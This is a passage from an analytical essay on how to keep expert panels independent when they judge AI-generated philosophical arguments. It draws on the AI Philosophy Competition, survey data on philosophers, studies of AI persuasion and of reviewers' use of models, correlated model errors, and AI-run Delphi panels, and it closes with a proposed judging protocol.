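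Panellists shouldn't spend long on small differences in the middle of the scale. Cooper and colleagues found that raters could usually explain why one had given 0.01 for strength and another 0.1, but for scores between about 0.2 and 0.8, they sometimes differed by up to 0.3 without any concrete reason. The organiser could let such differences stand and save discussion for larger ones, since the two meetings alone took eight or nine minutes for each of the 52 critiques.

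Even when the question is precise, raters may have to judge the conclusion itself. If a position depends explicitly on the claim that God exists, and a critique simply attacks that claim, the raters have to take a side on whether God exists. Cooper and colleagues found this problem less common than differences of interpretation, but it would arise more often on a panel whose members shared fewer basic assumptions. The organiser can at least ask panellists beforehand what they think of the conclusion. If the theists all reject an objection and the atheists all accept it, the scores probably reflect what the panellists already believed.

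### The AI Philosophy Competition

A panel of prominent philosophers is due to judge the first AI Philosophy Competition this winter. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley of the National University of Singapore organised it, with funding from Forethought Research. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. AI had to generate most of each essay, with some human guidance allowed, and entrants had to explain in a methodology report how they had produced it. The deadline was 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

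They have named twelve judges so far: Herman Cappelen, David Chalmers, Cian Dorr, Kenny Easwaran, Branden Fitelson, Hilary Greaves, Daniel Greco, John Hawthorne, Matthew Mandelkern, Jake Nebel, Rachel Sterken and Christian Tarsney. The best three essays will win $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and the judges can divide another $5,000 among entrants with creative methods.

The methodology reports are important because much of a good essay's quality could come from the person who guided the AI. The competition also accepts essays by autonomous AI agents, but a human "custodian" must provide a name and email address. In *A Request from an AI*, Weinberg (2026) describes an email from Clips, an AI agent that had written an essay of about 2,300 words but had not found a custodian. Clips stated in its draft methodology note that no human had supplied any premises. Weinberg considered whether the email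 might be a prank, which shows how hard it can be to verify an account of how a text was produced.

In their announcement, Goodsell and Thornley say a committee will judge the essays. They don't say whether the judges will score the essays separately before conferring, what criteria they will use, or whether anyone will publish the individual scores. The organisers could still privately collect a score and a few sentences of reasons from each judge before the committee confers, then publish them with the results.

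An earlier contest was more open about its judges' reasoning. In AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, the judges describe their backgrounds and comment on winning essays under their own initials, so readers can see who thought what. However, one judge, Bradford Saad, apologised for having had time to comment on only some of the winners. Comments written after a decision also don't show what each judge thought before it.

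The choice of judges could affect what we can learn about AI from the new competition. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* praises the panel but notes that it leans toward fairly technical areas of philosophy, where one might expect AI to do better. It says the judges may find the essays poor, or may find that AI-assisted work in a field such as formal epistemology is as good as philosophers' own work. The prizes won't show which of these happened, because the best essay wins even if all the essays are bad. To find out, the organisers would have to ask the judges a further question, such as whether they know of an objection that defeats the winning essay's main argument.

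The judges also know that AI generated most of every essay, so they can't be blind to its involvement unless the organisers mix in some essays by people. The Marc Sanders Foundation will try a different approach in 2027, with a one-time pilot prize in the philosophy of mind that permits AI assistance but does not require it (Weinberg 2026, *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027*). Entrants have to remove anything that reveals who they are, whether they used AI or which model they used. If the judges can't tell from the style, they can't favour or penalise AI-assisted essays. But the foundation lets authors decide whether AI helped enough to report, so any later comparison of AI-assisted papers with the rest will depend on how candid the authors are and how much help they think counts.

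## Shared causes of error that no protocol removes

All twelve judges in the AI Philosophy Competition could make the same mistake even if each records a score before talking to the others. Sealed scores stop the judges from influencing one another, but they don't remove influences the judges already shared or that reach them all through the essay. Some of these influences come from how the judges were chosen.

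### Who joins the panel

Organisers tend to invite people they know or have heard of, and those people often know one another. For example, all six people who rated critiques for Cooper and colleagues came from one research circle.

Inviting specialists can narrow a panel further, because some people specialise in a question after forming a view on it. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which 1,785 philosophers completed, 78 percent of specialists in the philosophy of religion who took a side on God's existence favoured theism, compared with 17 percent of other philosophers. The 2009 survey had also shown a gap. Twelve specialists chosen at random from those who took a side would include about nine theists, and twelve other philosophers about two. If both panels judged an AI-written argument for God's existence, they might well reach opposite verdicts even if no panellist influenced another,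 and most members of one panel would then be wrong. The gap over theism was by far the largest between specialists and other philosophers, so panels on most subjects would be less lopsided.

An organiser who selects people for their view on one question also affects the panel's views on others. In the same survey, physicalism correlated at 0.62 with naturalism (roughly, the view that philosophy should be continuous with science) and at −0.52 with theism. A panel of physicalists will therefore have few members inclined to question a naturalist premise. But philosophers don't divide neatly into camps. Ten answers chosen for how well they predicted the other answers explained only about 12 percent of the variation in those other answers.

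Organisers can try to balance a panel, but Bourget and Chalmers found that philosophers often misjudge how common different views are. Organisers also don't control who accepts. Only 23 percent of the philosophers invited to the 2020 survey completed it, and specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were about one and a half times as common among respondents as in the invited population. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) tested whether expertise removes the influence of extraversion on judgments about free will, and their data suggest it does not. If extraverted philosophers are more willing to join panels, a panel on free will could lean one way for that reason alone.

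### What philosophers learn together

About two-thirds of the respondents to the 2020 survey who named the country of their doctorate had earned it in the United States, and 80 percent of all respondents called themselves analytic philosophers. Many of them will have read the same texts and learned from the same examples. Where they trained was only weakly related to their views, with no reported correlation above 0.2, but philosophers who disagree about conclusions can still share habits of judgment without noticing.

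Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, looked for such habits in 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one scenario, a disease threatens to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other is a gamble with a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving no one. Some participants read how many people would be saved, and others read how many would die. The outcomes are the same, but 79 percent of philosophers preferred the gamble when they read about deaths and only 32 percent did when they read about people saved, compared with 83 and 43 percent of the other academics. At these rates, nine or ten members of a twelve-philosopher panel would choose the gamble if they read about deaths, and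 about four would if they read about people saved.

The order of questions mattered too. Participants judged whether it is wrong to save five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it toward one person, and whether it is wrong to save them by pushing or dropping someone into its path. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26 percent rated the two acts equally good or bad when they judged the diversion first, and 56 percent did when they judged it second. Among other philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 percent. The comparison included only 99 ethicists, so it doesn't show that specialists are more susceptible to question order, but it gives no sign that they are less so.

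Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half of the participants to consider other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over the boxcar cases, but the order effects did not shrink. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion. Philosophers sometimes have a bias of their own. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) studied whether people judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves. According to Schwitzgebel and Cushman, philosophers' answers shifted about as much as other people's, but in the opposite direction.

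These results don't show that philosophers' judgments are generally fragile. People may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which could justify the disease answers, though Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explains their results. They also failed to replicate their earlier finding that the order of cases changes which moral principles philosophers endorse. The boxcar effect did appear again in the 2020 survey. Among philosophers who would not push the man, 84 percent would divert the boxcar if they saw that question first, and 67 percent if they saw it second. But in 9,900 comparisons across all the survey's questions, only one other order effect was as clear.

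In these studies, the researchers could detect the effects because different participants saw different versions. A panel normally has one questionnaire, so any effect of its wording or order pushes every member in the same direction. An organiser can vary the order of the questions, but every member still reads the examples in the AI-written text in the same order and wording.

### One text for every reader

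Suppose an AI-written argument uses "free" in one sense in its second premise and in another in its conclusion, in prose so smooth that most readers miss the change. In a discussion, one panellist might lead the others into this mistake. If they read privately, the text can still mislead each of them, and they don't hear from the colleague who noticed the change.

In the Daily Nous post on AI-written philosophy, Eric Schwitzgebel worries about presuppositions "hidden in their word choices and sentence structures" that slip into a reader's mind. A commenter describes working to understand difficult passages by human philosophers on the assumption that the passages made sense, but no longer assumes this when the writer is an AI model. If all twelve panellists react like this, they could reject a difficult but sound argument, so a shared error can also count against the AI.

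Recent experiments show that AI-written arguments can persuade people of false claims. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had undergraduates answer questions about science, logic and probability and then discuss some of them with an AI model that had been told which answer to defend. On the last question, the model always argued against the student's first answer. In the first experiment, with 123 students, it persuaded them 82 percent of the time when its answer was false and 76 percent when it was true, a difference that could be due to chance. The students had little confidence on these questions, so they were easy to sway.

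The students in that experiment learned the correct answer after every conversation, which members of a philosophy panel rarely can. When participants got no such feedback, a model that was always wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38 percent of the time. Arguing for the truth helped only with people who were already very confident. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) raises the possibility that an argument can be compelling without accurate evidence.

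In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters. In text conversations about British policy, the AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. This advantage disappeared when the researchers limited an AI system to human-length messages at human writing speed, which suggests that the advantage came from the amount of information the AI provided. Philosophers on a panel can take their time over an essay, but if it makes many claims, they may still accept some unchecked. The AI's lead over human persuaders was only a little smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points against 7.0 among those who knew less.

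*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between AI and human writing, and results varied widely between studies. A panel can also share an error that comes from a human-written text.

Bad advice misleads experts too, though less than it misleads novices. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some accompanied by a wrong AI rating. When the AI was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. Hiding the source of advice may not help much, because in another experiment the paper describes, wrong advice made readers less accurate whether it was labeled as coming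 from an AI or a human.

A wrong answer can be especially convincing when it seems well supported. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered medical questions, saw an AI system's answer with its sources, and could then revise their own. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the AI's answer, and in 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign whether physicians saw the sources as supportive. The result may still be relevant to philosophy panels, because AI-written essays can also come with plausible citations.

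Philosophers judging an argument should do better than the people in these experiments. The undergraduates chatted for about a minute on average, and the radiologists saw only a rating, whereas philosophers can go through an argument line by line and know that they are supposed to look for flaws. But doctors sometimes learn later that a diagnosis was wrong and can improve as a result, and philosophers seldom get that chance. If the AI's prose is clear, some flaws will be easier to see, but readers may be less inclined to look for them. None of these experiments measured how often philosophers miss a flaw in a persuasive AI-written argument, so there is no good estimate of how often a whole panel would miss one.

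### Small fields and early opinions

In a small field, panellists have often read one another's work for years. Someone who knows that a famous colleague rejects every argument of a certain type can guess the colleague's verdict without seeing it, and may defer to the guess. In the second round, panellists who try to identify the author of an anonymous objection by its style may guess wrong and defer to someone who didn't write it.

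In ordinary peer review, style already gives some information about who or what wrote a paper. In the comments on the Daily Nous post, Eli Alshanetsky argues that if journals required human authorship, editors would have to trust an author's word or judge by how the prose sounds, and journals could no longer even pretend that review is anonymous.

Opinions also circulate in public before a panel opens. In the same comments, Kenny Easwaran, one of the competition's judges, mentions having heard that AI-generated proofs produce fewer reusable ideas than human ones, and adds that this may be inaccurate or may soon change. The remark is about mathematics, not any competition essay, but the other judges can read it, along with about fifty other comments on whether AI-written philosophy deserves attention.

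Suppose instead that the organiser asks a panel to judge an AI-generated argument that has been online for a month. If one panellist has published a rebuttal and another has read it, the second knows the first's judgment, and the panel has lost procedural independence before the organiser collects any judgments. If all twelve panellists have read a rebuttal by an outsider, their first-round judgments are still procedurally independent, but they could all repeat the outsider's mistake. In the Great Barrier Reef study, news reports of coral bleaching on the wrong reefs similarly raised estimates across several groups.

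### Twelve private errors or one shared error

Two hypothetical panels of twelve philosophers judge whether an argument succeeds. Each philosopher has a 30 percent chance of reaching the wrong verdict. On the first panel, errors are independent. One member might misread a premise and another might be tired, but no one's mistake makes anyone else's more likely. On the second panel, there is a 30 percent chance that one passage misleads all twelve members. Otherwise, they all judge correctly.

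The first panel will have three or four wrong verdicts on average, but the majority will usually be right. The chance that at least half of the members are wrong is about 12 percent, including an 8 percent chance of a tie. On the second panel, that chance is 30 percent, the same as the chance that a single philosopher is wrong.

Few passages would fool every reader, so the last column of the table adds a third panel. The text still has a 30 percent chance of containing a misleading passage, but each reader has a 20 percent chance of recognizing that it is misleading.

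| Number of experts | Private errors | Passage that misleads everyone | Passage that misleads four in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 24% |
| 12 | 12% | 30% | 29.9% |
| 24 | 3% | 30% | 30.0% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 30% | 30.0% |

The percentages are the chance that at least half of the experts are wrong. Adding experts almost eliminates the risk from private errors but doesn't reduce the risk from the passage that misleads everyone. With the passage that misleads four in five, a panel of twelve is more likely to be wrong than a single philosopher, who has a one in five chance of not being misled when the passage is present. On the panel, the experts who aren't misled will almost always be outvoted.

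The tally can also make outsiders far too confident. The second panel always votes twelve to nil, and it is right 70 percent of the time. Someone who treated these as twelve independent votes, each 70 percent likely to be right, would multiply the odds by 7/3 for every vote. Starting from even odds, they would put the odds that the panel was right at about 26,000 to 1, when the real odds are 7 to 3. In the earlier formula, the errors have a correlation of 1, so the effective number of experts is one.

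### When agreement comes from knowledge

One might object that people are worth asking because of their common training. Twelve logicians who all reject an invalid argument agree because they learned the same subject, and replacing half of them with people who had never studied logic would make the panel's verdicts more varied and less accurate. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves cite evidence that philosophy graduate students evaluate arguments and evidence substantially better than comparison groups, including schoolteachers.

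This objection is right about verdicts. Two logicians who are always correct give perfectly correlated verdicts across a set of arguments, but they make no errors, and the correlation that harms a panel is between errors.

The same training can produce both knowledge and shared errors. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study were sensible to pay attention to sources. When most of the physicians rating a question thought a source supported the AI's answer, the answer was correct 92.9 percent of the time, compared with 65.8 percent otherwise. Seeing the AI's answers and sources raised the physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But the same habit led them into error when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. A panel without this habit would avoid some shared errors but also miss many correct answers.

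An organiser who had the correct answers could subtract them from the experts' scores and see whether the remaining errors were correlated. Without them, knowledge and shared error can look exactly the same. Suppose philosophers score many arguments from 0 to 100, and each score is the correct score plus an error that the whole panel shares plus a private error. If these three parts are unrelated to one another, the variance of one expert's scores is the sum of the three variances. The covariance between two experts' scores is the variance of the correct scores plus the variance of the shared error, because those are the parts the two experts have in common. Here are two panels of twelve:

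| | Mostly shared knowledge | Mostly shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the correct scores | 400 | 100 |
| Variance of the shared error | 0 | 300 |
| Variance of each private error | 100 | 100 |
| Variance of one expert's scores | 500 | 500 |
| Covariance between two experts' scores | 400 | 400 |
| Correlation between two experts' scores | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Typical error of the panel's average | 3 points | 18 points |

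The organiser sees only the scores, which have the same variance and correlation on both panels. But the first panel's average is typically off by 3 points and the second's by 18. Collecting more scores of the same kind would not help, because the organiser still could not tell how much of the covariance comes from the correct scores and how much from the shared error.

Written reasons give the organiser a little more to check. If all twelve philosophers reject an argument because "free" changes its meaning between the second premise and the conclusion, anyone can check the text for that shift. If all twelve accept it and report no objection, the organiser has no particular line to check and can't tell whether the argument has no flaw or they all missed the same one.

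## Dependence introduced by AI tools

Panellists can also come to share a source of error while they work, by consulting the same AI model. Suppose five of twelve philosophers each ask one model whether an argument succeeds before they record a score. None of them has seen a colleague's judgment, so the panel still has procedural independence, but five of the scores depend partly on the same model. An organiser can create a similar dependence by using a model to summarise the panel's reasons, or by putting models on the panel.

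### Panellists who ask the same model

Reviewers in other fields already use AI a lot. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a program to recognise AI-written reviews and ran it on about 2,000 ICLR reviews from each year. It classed 0.1 percent of the 2022 reviews as AI-generated and 20 percent of the 2025 ones. At Nature Communications, the share rose from zero to 12 percent. The low figures for 2022 suggest that the program rarely mistakes human writing for AI writing. But detectors can disagree widely. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared two of them on reviews of about 600 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. One classed 24 percent of the reviews as fully AI-generated and the other only 5 percent, though both classed more than half as either written or polished by AI.

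Banning language models doesn't stop reviewers from using them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes an experiment at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning that randomly assigned some reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a rule allowing limited help. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5 percent of respondents under the ban said they had used a model anyway, and 36.5 percent of those allowed limited help said they had gone beyond it. The choice of rule barely affected scores or decisions. This is only mildly reassuring, because reviewers' errors can become more alike without changing the average score.

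Philosophers began discussing a case in their own field in 2026. Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* describes a PhD student who received two reports from a well-known journal, one detailed and fairly positive, the other recommending rejection. The student later came to believe that AI had written the positive one. Some publishers prohibit this outright, while others let referees use AI to improve their wording. One commenter argued that referees should use the most reliable permitted means of finding errors, which will sometimes include AI. Brian Weatherson replied that AI might improve some reviews, but that allowing it could lower their average quality because too many referees would go from double-checking with a model to letting it write the report.

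Consulting the same AI model creates a further problem for a panel that a single referee doesn't have, because it can make the panel's average less accurate even when it improves each member's score. Suppose twelve philosophers are each typically off by 20 points and their errors are independent. They all consult one model, which is also typically off by 20 points, and each submits the average of their own score and the model's. If the model's error is unrelated to theirs, each philosopher's typical error falls to about 14 points, so each has a good reason to consult it. But the panel's typical error rises from about 6 points to about 10, because half of the model's error, typically 10 points, is in every score and averaging the scores doesn't reduce it.

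The model would have to be twice as accurate as a philosopher for the panel to do as well as it would without AI. The harm is smaller if the philosophers' own errors are already correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, the panel's typical error rises only from about 10 points to about 11.

The result could be worse if the assistant is related to the model that wrote the argument. If the model mistakenly used "free" in two senses, the assistant may miss the shift when a panellist asks it to check the text.

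### How often models make the same mistake

A panellist might try to avoid this by consulting a model from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture, so switching should help. But it also found more correlation among the most accurate models, which panellists are likely to choose.

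Kohli found a smaller benefit from switching developers. Among the nine judges in that study, errors correlated at about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different developers. The comparison is weak because the study had only two same-developer pairs, but each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, while ten human annotators would have been equivalent to roughly 4 to 6 on the same kinds of question. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

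These models were from 2024 and 2025, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same pattern in an October test of 15 models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation for forecasts. Three models from different companies estimated the probability of 568 events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Part of this correlation comes from measuring error as the stated probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). By that measure, two forecasters who always say 50 percent have perfectly correlated errors, whatever they know. But the models also shared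 a real bias, since all three overestimated how often the events would happen.

The questions in these studies all had a short list of possible answers. A model that criticises a philosophical argument can raise any number of objections, so its mistakes might overlap less with another model's. But two models could easily overlook the same flaw, and the studies didn't measure that.

### Finding out who used what

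The organiser can ask panellists whether they used an AI model. They will probably answer more honestly if the question is anonymous, but the organiser then learns only how many used a model, not which scores to treat as linked. The organiser has a better chance of learning both if the panel permits AI and asks each member to name any model they used and describe what they asked it.

Writing style is a poor guide to whether AI wrote a paper. Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* describes a referee who was sure after 20 minutes that AI had written most of a paper, and an editor who was not sure.

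The organiser can also compare panellists' answers with those of AI models. This means putting the argument to several popular models, a few times each, before the panel begins, and keeping the answers hidden from the panellists. If three panellists later raise an objection that one of the models also raised, they may have got it from the model, or the objection may be obvious. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) deals with a similar ambiguity. It counts how often two models give the same wrong answer over repeated attempts, and compares this with the number expected given each model's error rate and how often other models' wrong answers coincide on that question. A wrong answer that every model tends to give is therefore weak evidence of a special link between two of them.

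The organiser can likewise discount objections that panellists without AI also raised. Checkable mistakes are the most revealing. If three panellists attack a premise that is in a model's summary of the text but not in the text itself, coincidence is unlikely.

Spiro looked for AI influence in another way, using 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT. The crowd's forecasts moved toward the models', but this was because both were closer to what happened. Once Spiro allowed for that, the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The study had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect that small, so some influence remains possible. The organiser of a philosophy panel can't make the same correction, because without an answer key they can't tell whether a panellist who moves toward a model's verdict is deferring to the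 model or moving toward the truth.

To test whether an AI model makes panellists' judgments less independent, the organiser could randomly assign half the panel to use it, then compare how closely the scores agree within each half over many arguments. Closer agreement among the panellists who used the model would indicate that it had made their scores more alike, but would not show whether it had given them knowledge or a shared error.

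### Summaries that every panellist reads

Everyone on a Delphi panel reads the same summary, so an AI summariser can make panellists' judgments less independent even if they never use AI themselves. A human organiser can also leave out or play down a decisive objection, but a model related to the one that wrote the argument may be especially likely to treat the argument's central flaw as minor.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested what such summaries leave out. Eighteen models summarised 1,000 Americans' opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. A separate program, trained on human ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion. On tariffs, the opinions of people who thought most Americans disagreed with them scored up to 0.08 lower than everyone else's. Opinions with unusual content or reasoning scored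 0.03 to 0.04 lower on average, whereas randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by at most 0.002.

These gaps are small, and the scoring program agreed only moderately with human raters. Summarising twelve comments is also much easier than summarising a thousand. But the finding about unusual reasoning is worrying for a philosophy panel, because the most valuable comment there may be an objection only one person raises.

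In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gather published evidence and answer the questionnaire as an extra respondent, while an expert human facilitator analysed everyone's reasons and wrote up the conclusions. On 19 of 20 questions about treating insomnia, Gemini's rating was on the same side as the majority of six sleep specialists. Its reasons were narrower than the specialists' reasons, which also drew on experience, practicality and how treatment should change over time.

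Google funded the study. The panels had only one round, so it doesn't test summaries between rounds, but it does show another way a model can make judgments less independent. Gemini helped the facilitator prepare the questionnaires for two later panels on exercise training, so the experts rated statements that the model may have helped shape. This could explain some of the model's agreement with the experts.

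An organiser who uses an AI summary can check it by tracing each point back to a first-round comment. If a point appears in the summary and in several second-round comments, but in no first-round comment, the summariser introduced it. To measure the summary's effect, the organiser can send it to half the panel and the full comments to the other half, then compare how the two halves change their scores. A small panel may not need a summary, since twelve comments of 300 words each come to 3,600 words, shorter than most philosophy papers.

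### A Delphi panel made of models

An organiser could also replace the panellists with a language model. Bertolotti and Mari (2025), in *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, had one model play both the organiser and every expert, giving each expert a random nationality, education and field. They argued that conformity would be a negligible problem because no simulated expert had a stronger or weaker personality than the others.

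Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested the idea much more thoroughly. Each panel consisted of five copies of a model, each with a different persona, a written description of the expert it should play. For questions about cyberattacks, the personas were a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona gave an estimate and reasons without seeing the others'. A model acting as mediator then summarised the estimates and arguments without attributing them, and each persona revised or confirmed its estimate.

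The method is meant for estimating quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as the chance that an attacker with AI help will succeed. Lorenz and Fritz therefore tested it on related quantities with known values, the success rates of AI agents on three sets of hacking tasks. They hid one result and asked the panel to estimate it from the others. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the two leading models they used, correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. Their average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the other agents' average.

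The panels used the evidence, not just the pattern of the numbers. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and tasks, the correlation turned negative on two of the three sets. Memory doesn't explain the accuracy. On the set most likely to have been in the training data, the models' errors were about three to four times larger when they had to recall the rates with no other information. However, these tests used a single round, so they show that the models can estimate such rates but not that exchanging reasons helps.

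Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three human studies with AI panels, this time in two rounds. One was the ransomware study described earlier, which had nine cybersecurity experts.

| Study | How the AI panels compared with people |
|---|---|
| Chance of developing malware with AI help | GPT-5.1 differed from one human panel by 5.0 points on average and Opus 4.1 by 12.8. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. |
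| Ransomware attacks | The AI panels were close to the experts on probabilities. For the number of attackers with the most capable AI, the medians were 27 (GPT-5.1), 175 (Opus 4.1) and 30 (experts). |
| Sea-level rise from melting ice | For 2050 with high warming, both AI medians were about 65 mm and the experts' was 120 mm. For 2300, the two AI medians differed by a factor of 2.6. |

The AI panels' answers were usually closest to people's on questions near a known baseline. Agreement with human experts is weaker evidence than the tests with known answers, because models learn from much of what experts read and write and could share the experts' mistakes.

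### Why five personas are not five experts

On the ransomware questions, two personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4.

These gaps allow a rough estimate of the effective number of experts. Treat each estimate as the true value plus an error from the model and a separate error from the persona. Two personas on one model share the model's error, so they differ only in their persona errors. The gap between models is twice as large, which makes the variance of the model errors four times that of the persona errors. The model's error is then four-fifths of the total error variance, and all five personas share it, so r is 0.8:

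effective number before mediation = 5/(1 + 4 × 0.8) = 1.19

After mediation, the gap between models is 8.8 times the gap between personas. That makes r about 0.99 and the effective number 1.01. These figures are approximate because they come from only two models, and any error that both models share would lower the effective number further.

A persona changes which considerations a model emphasises, but not what the model knows or how it interprets text. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists in the malware study with five copies of one general forecaster, the panel's estimates moved by only 2 to 3 points on average.

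For example, the briefing for one question in the ransomware study gave an average ransom of $550,000 among victims who pay, and a payment rate of 30 percent. The human experts started from $550,000, as intended. On both models, four of the five personas mistakenly multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, while the fifth read the question correctly.

The mediator on the Opus 4.1 panel then reported an average of $254,000 and noted that one expert's estimate was notably higher. That expert, the persona with the correct reading, cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." This was deference, and it happened without the personality differences that Bertolotti and Mari thought were necessary for following the crowd. The corresponding persona on the GPT-5.1 panel kept its estimate and suggested, correctly, that the others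 were answering a different question.

Lorenz and Fritz found the misreading in the reasoning traces, the working text a model produces before its answer. The Opus panel's written reasons gave no sign of it. Once they had reworded the question, every persona on both models started within 6 percent of $550,000. Using two base models had not prevented the mistake, because both made it. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gives another reason to distrust agreement among simulated panellists.

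### What AI can add to a panel

AI panels are cheap and easy to repeat. A human Delphi study typically takes three or four months. Rerunning the ransomware study took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Opus 4.1. The researchers could also rerun a study with one change. When they added recent observations of the ice sheets, the GPT-5.1 panel's median estimates of sea-level rise fell by 11 to 28 percent.

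The organiser of a philosophy panel could first test the questions on an AI panel. If some personas take "succeeds" to mean that the argument is valid and others that its conclusion is true, the organiser can clarify the question before any philosopher sees it. This doesn't link the philosophers' judgments to a model's verdict, as long as the organiser keeps the AI panel's answers private.

AI may also find errors that people miss. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews were better than reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. They also cite two less one-sided comparisons. In one, editors of a cardiology journal rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria without knowing which reviews were by AI. In the other, human reviewers of 119 medical papers raised more detailed and varied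 points than ChatGPT did.

Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) reports AI checks of mathematics papers that authors had posted online. The checks found major errors, meaning that a central claim needed reworking, in about 6 percent of 656 papers from before August 2026 and about 1.5 percent of 137 papers from August and September. Tim Gehrunger, who wrote the post, mentions that many mathematicians now run their drafts through a model first. This may explain the drop, although the later figure represents only two papers.

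Philosophers have less evidence of this kind. One commenter at Daily Nous gave a rough draft to Claude Opus 4.6 and got back a review that missed the draft's main weakness and rated it publishable with minor revisions. The commenter's opponent replied that models do better with narrow tasks, such as extracting the premises of one section and checking whether the conclusion follows from them.

It is safer to use AI to find objections than to vote, because panellists can check an objection against the text. If a model points out that an argument changes the meaning of "free", panellists can confirm this themselves, whether or not other models would have raised the same objection. But when one model finds nothing wrong, a second model that also finds nothing may add little reassurance, because both may miss the same flaws.

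When an organiser consults many models, a lone dissenting answer is worth little without a reason that someone can check. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right about 98.7 percent of the time. Tallies of AI verdicts can also confuse people. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants with three AI advisers usually became more accurate whether or not the advisers agreed, but a near-even split among five undermined their decisions.

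If models do give verdicts, the organiser should report them separately from the philosophers'. Averaging the scores of twelve people and five personas of one model would give that model 29 percent of the weight. The organiser should count those personas as one judge and put any further effort into adding different base models, which at least differ more than personas do. The AAAI-26 conference similarly kept the sources apart, adding one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers.

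Panellists who want help from a model should lock their first-round judgment before asking, since radiologists who did this relied less on the AI. They should then disclose the model's name and version, what they asked and what it answered. If two philosophers raise the same objection after consulting the same model, they probably didn't find it independently, and the organiser needs this record to know to count it once.

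## A protocol for judging AI-generated positions, step by step

An organiser could combine the safeguards from the earlier sections in one protocol, though nobody has tested the combination. Some steps are based on experiments, mostly with questions that have known answers, and the others are inferences from what tends to go wrong on panels.

| Step | What could go wrong without it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
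| 1. Recruit philosophers from rival schools | Most members have the same blind spots | Inference, with weak support from experiments on AI models |
| 2. Register the questions, scales and aggregation rule | The organiser chooses a rule after seeing which verdict it gives | Inference from common practice in experiments |
| 3. Record each panellist's view of the issue before they read the text | Opinions about the conclusion pass for judgments of the argument | Inference |
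| 4. Have panellists read alone and disclose any AI use | Several ratings depend on one colleague or one model | Some evidence for judging before seeing AI advice; disclosure is an inference |
| 5. Seal the first ratings and reasons | Panellists adjust their scores to match other people's | Evidence from scientific reviewers |
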